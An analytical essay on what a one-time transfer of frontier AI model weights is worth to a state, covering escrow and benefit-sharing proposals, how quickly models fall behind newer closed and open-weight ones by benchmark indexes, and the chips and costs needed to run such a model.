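# Obsolescence of frontier AI model weights and what a one-time transfer is worth to a state

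## What a one-time transfer of model weights gives a state

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with a fairly short program that specifies how to combine them, they determine how the model responds to any input. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Training can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the resulting file and suitable computers can run the model.

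In a one-time transfer, one state gives another the weights of models that already exist, or guarantees their later release, without promising newer models, hardware or support. The transfer could form part of an agreement in which some states accept limits on building advanced AI and get the use of it in return. The transferred weights become outdated because they stay the same while developers keep replacing their most capable models, known as frontier models.

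### Training a model and running one

Training is the expensive part, and it happens once. The developer's computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model predicts the text better. Further rounds of training then make the model follow instructions, and when training ends, the weights stop changing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports computing costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models that are small by today's standards.

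Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work out of it. Each use costs very little, but the costs continue for as long as the model is used, because every answer takes time on specialised chips. Dennis and colleagues also point to evidence that models do better at mathematics and reasoning with more computing power per question. A holder short of chips therefore gets fewer and worse answers.

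Running a model does not change its weights, so a copy that arrives in January will work just as well in December. It will contain nothing about the months in between. The state can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on its own data, to adapt it to a national language or a ministry's paperwork, but this will not turn it into the developer's next model.

Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They send requests to the developer's data centre through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) notes that the supplier can monitor these requests, filter the answers, slow the service down, cap the number of copies running at once, or end access at any time. Foreign customers of the US company Anthropic lost access in June 2026, when a US export order led it to disable its two most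 advanced models for everyone. A state that runs the weights on its own machines avoids all of these controls, but remains subject to any restrictions the developer trained into the model before delivery.

### The bargain and the fear behind it

Dennis and colleagues argue that racing to build frontier AI is costly and risky, and that most entrants will lose. A state may do better by cutting its own investment and taking a share of the leader's gains, provided that the leader's promise to share is credible. They compare the deal to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities in one scheme.

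The proviso about credibility matters most here, because a state that winds up its AI programme loses teams and suppliers that would take years to replace, while the provider of AI access can end it in an afternoon. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient which had planned around the promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before the deal, and that a provider could threaten to revoke access unless the dependent state adopts a policy it dislikes. Promises of this kind generally have a poor record. For decades the United Nations has had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it.

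Justen states this fear most sharply, with China as the recipient. If Beijing stopped its most advanced work in return for a promise, Washington could defect, keep the technology and leave China with "little to show for its costly commitment". His rule of thumb is that benefits that are easy to revoke need more credible promises behind them. Cash is hard to take back once paid, while API access is very easy to end. He expects the problem to get worse, because a state with extremely advanced AI might be able to break its commitments with almost no consequences, and treaties, a good track record and penalties agreed in advance would then no longer make its promises credible.

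Weights appeal to a recipient state because the supplier has little control over them after the transfer. Dennis and colleagues list this as a danger, noting that once AI capabilities spread widely, recalling them or restricting their use becomes practically impossible under some forms of access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states that depend on foreign AI to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, instead of relying on a distribution channel that somebody else controls.

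A state's copy of a model is safe from remote shutdown only if the machines running it are also safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that regularly needs a newly signed certificate from an outside party, without which the chip slows down or stops. Belfield intends this as a defence against smuggling. But a state that ran its transferred model on such chips, or in a data centre rented from a foreign company, could suddenly lose the ability to use the model even though it still had the weights.

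The supplier also takes a risk, because once the weights have arrived, the recipient can go back to building advanced AI and the supplier has nothing to withdraw. This is partly why Justen classes handing over frontier weights as sharing power, a much bigger concession than sharing benefits. For ordinary benefit sharing, he suggests models one to three generations behind the best. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected a new generation every one to two years. On those figures, a cautious supplier's "transferred frontier model" could be one to six years out of date when it arrived.

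### Escrow

Escrow is a compromise in which a third party holds the weights and must release them to the recipient under stated conditions, for instance if the supplier cuts off service. Until then the supplier gives up nothing, and the recipient knows that the supplier would lose its exclusive hold on the model by cutting off service.

Most writing on escrow and AI concerns a deposit made in the opposite direction. In the arrangement that Justen sketches, each party leaves something valuable with a neutral holder and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could make a credible commitment to hold back on AI, describes escrow in the same way, with a deposit that can be increased until the promise is credible. The difficulties with these deposits also matter for weights. It is unclear when the depositor should get its resources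 back, and a repayment schedule tied to the calendar or to milestones in AI development may send a weak signal. A deposit of politically feasible size may be small compared with the potential gains from powerful AI. A party with powerful AI might also steal its deposit back.

If weights are released from escrow, the supplier keeps its own copy and loses only its sole ownership of the model. The size of that loss depends on how far ahead the model still is. Money in escrow roughly holds its value while the parties argue about whether the condition for release has been met, but weights keep losing value. The supplier's penalty for a cut-off is therefore largest just after the deposit and shrinks over time, unless the supplier has to add newer models to the escrow.

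Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an arrangement close to escrow but without a third party. The supplier places its model on secure chips inside other states so that it cannot take the model back, the hosts cannot extract the weights, and the hosts' use stays private. This would ease both sides' fears, but it depends on hardware that neither side can defeat, and they concede that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model. The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal to split encrypted weights among several states is similar.

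### Four parts of access

The phrase "access to AI" is too vague for a contract because it covers four separate things, and a promise of one does not include the others.

- **Existing weights:** the file for a model that is already trained, in the recipient's hands or in escrow.
- **Successor models:** the later models that replace it, as weights or as a service.
- **Compute:** the chips, data centres and electricity that inference needs, for as long as anyone uses the model.
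- **Upkeep:** updates, security patches for the model and the software around it, and people who know how to operate it.

An API customer gets chips and maintenance as part of the service, and usually successor models too, since the developer wants to sell them. The developer can cut off all of these at once by ending access. The developer can't cut off a holder of transferred weights this way, but the holder has to find its own chips, maintenance and successor models.

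The published proposals divide these parts up very differently. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a leading state could share: the resources that go into AI development (compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods); access to finished systems, through apps, APIs or downloadable weights; and money, through taxes, a global fund or company pledges. Development resources are an awkward way to compensate a state that has promised not to build advanced AI, since it has given up training, though it could still use the chips to run models and the people to maintain them. Money is the most flexible, but it buys frontier access only if the supplier state lets its companies sell.

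They also warn that sharing a large amount of one resource "in isolation" may be worth little, such as chips without the engineers to use them, or training data without the chips. Weights are not among their examples, but the same logic applies, because a ministry can't use a 2.8-trillion-parameter model if it has nowhere to run it. They think any serious scheme would combine several of the options.

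Belfield considers a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies jointly train frontier models. Members could get access to a finished model in two ways. The partnership could host it centrally and let users call it over the network, which is better for security. Or it could send the weights to a licensed public or private body in each member country, which would fine-tune the model and serve it to local users. The second option saves time and computing cost, and some members may insist on it. Inspectors would watch the licensed bodies for illicit copying and for fine-tuning that gave the model dangerous abilities. After training a model, the partnership could also sell or transfer the chips it used to the licensed bodies and buy the next generation for itself.

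His analogy is a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. The analogy is good for security but misleading for supply. Reactors burn their fuel, so everybody expects the next shipment. A model never runs out, so a single delivery looks complete. But a model becomes outdated as better ones are developed, whereas enriched uranium is no less useful when the plant starts making a better kind.

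Two further proposals aim to secure access to successor models. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, considers a partnership of middle powers that would train its own models and guarantee its members access to them and some say in their development. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, an AI policy researcher, proposes that such countries build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, they would demand that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale to them.

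| Proposal | Existing weights | Successor models | Compute | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues: development resources | No | Only if the recipient trains them | Yes | Partly, through skilled staff |
| Dennis and colleagues: API access | Use, no copy | If the supplier offers them | Comes with the service | Comes with the service |
| Dennis and colleagues: downloadable weights | Yes | No promise | No | No |
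| Dennis and colleagues: financial proceeds | Money only | Money only | Money only | Money only |
| Belfield: central API | Use, no copy | Yes, while the partnership lasts | Comes with the service | Comes with the service |
| Belfield: licensed national body | Yes, under inspection | Yes, while the partnership lasts | Older chips, by sale or transfer | Left to the licensed body |
| Leicht: compute for access | Use, no copy | Yes, if on sale in the US | Built by the recipient | Comes with the service |

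After a breakdown in relations, a recipient might still have money, chips or data centres, but only the two arrangements marked "Yes" under existing weights would leave it with a frontier developer's finished model. One of them offers only the weights. The other is open to allies of the United States, who have the least to fear from a cut-off, and Belfield leaves the terms for states outside the partnership to further research.

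### The question after delivery

Suppose a state signs an agreement that guarantees only existing weights. It gives up any frontier work of its own and receives a model that is among the best in the world on that day. What does it have after six, twelve and twenty-four months?

If a state's chips still run and its engineers have stayed, the model still does everything it did on the first day. That may be enough for translating documents or sorting tax records. The model's age matters more when someone is using a newer one against the state. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much routine cyber defence does not need a frontier model, but that attackers' tools keep improving, and they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity".

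The value the agreement adds at any date is the transferred model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download without signing an agreement. When that lead reaches zero, the state is keeping its promise in exchange for a model no better than one it could have had for free.

Whether a one-time transfer of weights is worthwhile depends on what the state gave up for it. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Most signatories would therefore give up little, and even a short-lived advantage might justify that. China would give up a great deal, and a single set of weights would do little to make up for it.

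The supplier fulfils its side of the agreement when it delivers the weights, but the recipient must observe the limits for as long as the agreement lasts, even as the weights become slightly less valuable each month. A supplier that wants the limits to hold therefore has its own reason to care how quickly the weights become obsolete.

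## How fast a frontier model falls behind newer and free models

A transferred model falls behind as companies release better closed models, which they sell as a service without handing over the weights, and as other companies put free models on the internet. The newer closed models matter to a state if its rivals use them, and the free ones reduce the lead that the agreement gives it.

### One scale for many tests

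Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. A single benchmark is a poor measure of how far a model has fallen behind, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and later models get nearly everything right. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

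The statistics come from school examinations, where boards have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ( a_b × (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise above that point. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model needs to have taken only some of the tests.

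The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at exactly 150. Every other score has a margin of error, often two or three points either way, so a one-point difference between two models means little.

Scores from different editions of the index are not easy to compare either. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the table Epoch AI published in October 2025 and 147 in the September 2026 table, though the model had not changed. Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. It can now estimate, for example, a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

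### How fast the frontier moves

Suppose a state had received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day it came out as the best model in the world. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) at 158.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162.5. On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The 174 score comes from the new method, but it is comparable with the others because the change moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average.

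Our imaginary state would be 24 points behind after 15 months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126, about as far below GPT-5 as GPT-5 is now below the best model. The industry took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 15 months to improve by about that much again.

Over a longer period the pace is steadier. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Since then the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without that ability. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the record by date instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

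In 2026 the pace picked up. The record rose by more than 11 points in the five months from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 28 a year. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above what the earlier trend predicted but is "just one data point". There is also evidence from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which examined how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic. Capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate, which also covers only one company.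 A negotiator planning in late 2026 should probably work with a range of 14 to 28 points a year.

METR also measures models by their time horizon, which is easier to picture than points on an index. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

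If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year (12 / 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10). A transferred model that stayed at 27-hour tasks would then be competing with models that can do 270-hour tasks, or nearly seven working weeks. This is an extrapolation, and nobody knows whether the trend will last the year.

The trend also applies mainly to software work with answers that a computer can check, and the same METR update found less progress on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations but its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A ministry that wants policy advice from its transferred model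 will therefore notice the model's age less than one that wants software.

### Measuring the distance to free models

The usual measure of the distance between open-weight models and the frontier is the open-weight lag, which is how many months earlier a closed model reached the level of today's best open one. Several groups have measured it, using different tests and counting rules.

Epoch uses the ECI and averages the lag over a period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another general index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counts only the 23 open models (out of 324) that outscored every earlier open model. It measures each one's lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same rule to a newer Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time, and dates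 each open model from the day its weights became public.

A 2026 comparison uses 17 individual benchmarks instead of a general index to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such crossings. Eight of the benchmarks are private, meaning developers can't see the questions, and nine are public.

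Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that tests go stale, so *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and times how long open models took to match the closed model that opened each era. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's time horizons. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the ECI limited to hacking and computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) gives the judgement of a researcher who builds open models.

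| Source | Date | Yardstick | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | 3 months, 7 points |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Judgement | About 6 months, likely to stay at 6 to 9 |
| 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
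| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Four benchmarks for agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

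### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Cloutier and colleagues say developers can easily train their models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks. Lambert also thinks public benchmarks are easier to overfit, and that American companies have a better idea of which abilities matter in practice. If open-model developers train on benchmark-like tasks more than closed-model developers do, public tests would understate how far open models lag, which would explain why the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests.

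Private tests are biased in the other direction. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies rather than the developer's own service, and a host may run a model slightly incorrectly, which lowers its score. The figure of 8 to 10 months could therefore be somewhat too high, though the true figure is probably still above 4 months.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day between open releases and drops when a new open model comes out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better open model had come out and the lag had grown to 93 days. By yaroslavvb's count, the lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months since 2023.

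This sawtooth makes trends unreliable. In June 2026 Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed that a straight line through one index put the lag at zero on that date, while the average lag over 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. Raschka's measurement of 93 days dates from 3 December. Cloutier and colleagues found that the lag halved with each era, but three eras are very few points for a trend. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

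The gap grew from 7 points in October 2025 to 8 in May 2026, but this does not show that open models lost ground, because point gaps can change between editions. Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but the September 2026 edition puts those two models 3 points apart. The lag in months is easier to compare, and it rose from three to four.

Open models are probably three to six months behind in general ability, but the gap seems closer to six to ten months in computer security, visual reasoning and tests that developers can't prepare for. A state buying access to AI is likely to care about real work and often about security, so it should lean towards the longer estimate.

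### How open models catch up

The companies behind the best closed models have far more money and chips than their open rivals, and Lambert says he and many other experts expected the gap to widen. He wonders whether it hasn't partly because performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on training. Each tenfold increase in computing power then adds about the same amount of performance, so a rival with a tenth of the computing power is only one such step behind.

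Ideas also spread between companies. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes a research advance, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead, and then other companies work out what it did and copy it. Lambert adds that Chinese developers build openly on one another's work, so a good method spreads quickly among them.

Distillation speeds this up. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model, usually through the paid API, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, so the weaker model benefits from training that someone else paid for. Lambert thinks a large part of the catching up comes from open developers constantly distilling the strongest closed models on sale. As long as the supplier's companies sell access to a transferred model, or to a better successor, those sales help produce the free models that erase the transferred model's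 lead.

Distillation may become less useful. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, now makes up more of the later stages of training, and Lambert argues that in this kind of training a model's own experience matters more than the best available teacher. His *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) also suggests that closed companies might dominate continuous learning from how customers use their products. An open developer doesn't get that feedback from users who run the weights on their own computers. If either change takes hold, open models will catch up more slowly and a transferred model will keep its lead for longer.

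### How long the lead lasts

Call the transferred model's lead over the best open model the margin, M. At handover the lead is g points. Open models gain r points a year while the transferred model stays the same, so after t years

M(t) = g − r t

and the lead is gone when t = g / r. Epoch's figure for the average lead of closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, which gives g. For r, the trend of 14 points a year comes from closed models, but open ones have gained at almost the same speed: the best open model scored 144.8 in July 2025 (Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking) and 157.3 in July 2026 (Kimi K3). With g = 8 and r = 14, the lead lasts 8/14 of a year, or just under seven months.

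Epoch's scores make it possible to check this against three models that led the index on the day they came out.

| Model and release date | Lead over the best open model | Lead should last | First open models at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.2 points | 4.5 months | GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, after 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 8.6 points | 7.4 months | Kimi K3, after 7 months |
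| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 11.5 points | 9.8 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, after 5 months |

The last result uses Raschka's index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, because the September edition of the ECI is too old to include the Kimi model. The formula predicts the length of the lead well for GPT-5.2 Pro, but badly overestimates it for one of the other two models and badly underestimates it for the other. Bigger leads did not last longer. Open models improve in jumps when a strong developer publishes something, and g and r can't be used to predict when that will happen. All three leads lasted between five and eight months, so "about half a year" is a better planning figure than the formula's estimate to the nearest month.

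Seven months is much longer than the four that Epoch measured directly, partly because the frontier was moving faster than its long-run trend. It gained more than 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 21 a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of four and a half months.

The other reason is that the lag and the margin measure different things. The lag is the time since the release of the first closed model that still scores higher than a new open model. The margin is how long a given closed model lasts before a free one overtakes it. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, and the first closed model with a higher score dated from March, so its lag was a little over four months. It had also passed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The margin is never shorter than the lag and usually longer, and it is the one that matters to a state with a copy of the older model.

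The best open model is level with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the two are also level on the ECI, Fable 5.2 led the best open model by about 8 points when it came out in November 2026. A state that received Fable 5.2 that day could expect to stay ahead of free models until about June 2027, or only until the end of February 2027 if open models gain 28 points a year.

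This assumes that the supplier hands over its best model on the day of its release. For ordinary benefit sharing, Justen suggested transferring models one to three generations old. On the same figures, a model six months old on delivery is one point better than what the recipient could download, which is within the margin of error, and a year-old model is six points worse. If the supplier deposits a new model in escrow and cuts off service eight months later, the escrowed copy will probably give the recipient nothing that free models don't.

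The table combines the trends for a model that is the best in the world when it is handed over. It assumes that closed and open models both gain 14 points a year and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The two-year figures extrapolate these trends very far and mostly show how quickly they compound.

| Months after handover | Points behind the newest closed model | Task length of new models, relative to the transferred one | Position against the best free model |
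|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1× | 8 points ahead |
| 6 | 7 | 3× | 1 point ahead |
| 12 | 14 | 10× | 6 points behind |
| 24 | 28 | 100× | 20 points behind |

### Whether points on an index mean anything in use

All these figures assume that a point on the ECI measures something a state would want, and there are good reasons to doubt that. On 17 November 2026 Epoch published a test of six models, including the two that lead the ECI, on real tasks from its own office. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work. This is partly because of the software Anthropic has built around the model, which a transfer of weights would not include.

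Lambert also objects that an index's average can make two models look nearly equal when one is much worse at a single important capability. A state that needs that capability would find the free model useless, and its transferred model would stay valuable for longer than seven months. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks also suggests a longer useful life.

Two other factors shorten the useful lead. An 8-point lead doesn't matter for jobs that both models can do well enough, and which jobs those are depends on what governments want the models for. Stewart (2026) also reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology, so a free model may become better value while it still performs worse.

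I would put more weight on the private tests than on the general indexes here, simply because they are harder to prepare for.

### Whether free models will keep coming

A frontier model's lead over free models shrinks only because developers keep publishing better weights, and no treaty obliges them to. Interconnects argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since training costs money and free weights bring in little direct revenue.

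Some companies already withhold or delay the weights of some models. Alibaba has published many open models, but Epoch AI lists others, such as Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026), as available only through an API. Moonshot did publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but when it started selling access on 23 October, it only promised them for 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A twelve-day delay does no harm, but a company that found the delay profitable could easily make it longer.

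Developers may also leave out dangerous skills, for instance by keeping material on cyberattacks out of the training data. The gap in security skills, already six to seven months, would then widen, and a transferred model that kept those skills would hold its value for longer in that field. A supplier would probably not agree to hand over such a model.

Governments could also restrict open weights. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A later administration could decide differently, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights or require a licence for each release.

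Such a decision would leave free models further behind, because the strongest ones are Chinese. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model would be Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026 and matches a closed model from 175 days earlier. The best free model would then be six months behind closed models instead of three, and the transferred model would stay ahead of it for about twice as long.

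If every developer stopped publishing weights, r would be zero. The recipient would keep whatever lead it had over downloadable models but fall further behind closed ones.

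## The computing power needed to run a transferred model

The number of chips a state needs to run transferred weights depends on the size of the model, the number of users and, above all, whether those users chat with the model or give it long tasks.

Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the best stand-in for one is a large open-weight model. Kimi K3 is a good choice because *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same size range. All three work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures how fast AI chips run real models.

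### Fitting the model into memory

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chips go back to the weights for every token they produce, and a hard drive is far too slow for that, so the whole model has to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The space it takes up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's own description of the model, specifies 4 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4 terabytes in total. The chip designer AMD (2026) found that the file takes up 1.56 terabytes. The file is larger because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits, and because Moonshot keeps about 2% of the weights at 16 bits.

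One server usually holds eight AI chips. On eight of AMD's MI355X chips, K3's weights fill two-thirds of the memory, and a conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, raises that to 71%. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, sets the minimum at one server of eight Nvidia B300 chips. Nvidia's B200 has a third less memory than the B300, so eight B200s fall just short of holding the weights, and a state with B200s needs sixteen.

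K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of 896 blocks of weights called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for any one token. About 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are active for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, whether the server has one user or a thousand. This makes a very large model expensive to run for a small number of users. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips, eight times the minimum.

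### Serving millions of people

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that inference costs grow with the number of users. A state that receives a free copy of the weights avoids all the training costs but must still pay the full cost of inference.

If 10 million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, counting their prompts, the model's reasoning and its answers, they would use 200 billion tokens a day, or an average of 2.3 million a second.

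SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives a measured speed of 6,083 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. At that speed, an eight-chip server handles about 48,700 tokens a second, and the 10 million users need 48 servers, or about 380 chips.

That is probably too few chips. SemiAnalysis tested with coding agents, which repeatedly send the model the same long text. The token count includes this repeated text, which the server can process with little computation. Ordinary chat contains less repetition. On the day of K3's release, before outside engineers had spent a month tuning the software, vLLM reported a little over 2,000 tokens a second per chip in its highest-throughput setting. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the same users need about 1,160 chips.

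Use also varies over the day. If use in the busiest hour is three times the average, the range becomes 1,100 to 3,500 chips. A state that can't get that many can slow the service down, because each chip produces more tokens in total when each user gets them more slowly. A B300 produces 7,855 tokens a second if each user gets 30 a second, but only 2,027 if each user gets 200.

SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of renting a B300 at $3 an hour. At that price, 3,500 chips cost about $92 million a year, or $9 per user, which most governments could afford.

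### Agents need far more

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling on other programs. To measure how much computing agents use, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, replayed recorded sessions of their own firm's coding agents. The median session had 65 turns, and at each turn the model typically read 142,000 tokens and wrote 444. Multiplying the medians gives a rough total of over 9 million tokens per session, roughly the daily use of 460 of the chat users.

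The total is so large because the agent sends the model the entire history of the task at every turn. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, a session of *N* turns makes the model read about

a × N(N + 1) / 2

tokens. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the tokens, until the history reaches the model's limit and the agent has to shorten it. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts agents at 20 to 100 turns per task, so 65 is not unusual. As models take on longer tasks, a recipient's need for chips will rise even if the number of users stays the same.

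Servers reduce the computation needed by saving their work on the earlier part of the history. Up to 95% of the input in these sessions is repeated, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated input. But the saved work has to fit in the memory left over after the weights are loaded. On one B300 server running K3, that memory holds saved work for about 3.25 million tokens. Chen and colleagues found that above about eight simultaneous sessions, the server had to discard saved work and redo it, and its total output stopped rising.

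DeepSeek V4 Pro, a smaller Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, left room for about 43 million tokens on the same kind of server. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agent sessions on it at once, with 91% of the input coming from saved work. A state with few chips might do better with a somewhat weaker model that many more officials can use at the same time.

The table applies the B300 speeds to three groups of users. The chips cover average demand only, and the rent is $3 per chip per hour.

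| Users | Tokens a day | Chips | Rent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people chatting | 200 billion | 380 to 1,160 | $10 to $30 million |
| 10,000 officials, four agent sessions a day each | 370 billion | 700 | $19 million |
| 1 million officials, four agent sessions a day each | 37 trillion | 70,000 | $1.9 billion |

Ten thousand officials using agents need about as much computing power as 10 million citizens using a chatbot. A million officials using agents need 70,000 chips, nearly three times the 24,000 in Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers. Those 70,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

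Running the model on its own servers saves a state money only if the servers stay busy. At Moonshot's API prices, a typical agent session costs about $4.50. On a B300 server rented at retail prices and busy day and night, the same session costs about $1.30. If the server is busy less than about 30% of the time, the API is cheaper, though the state may reasonably pay extra for a service that no foreign company can turn off.

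### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

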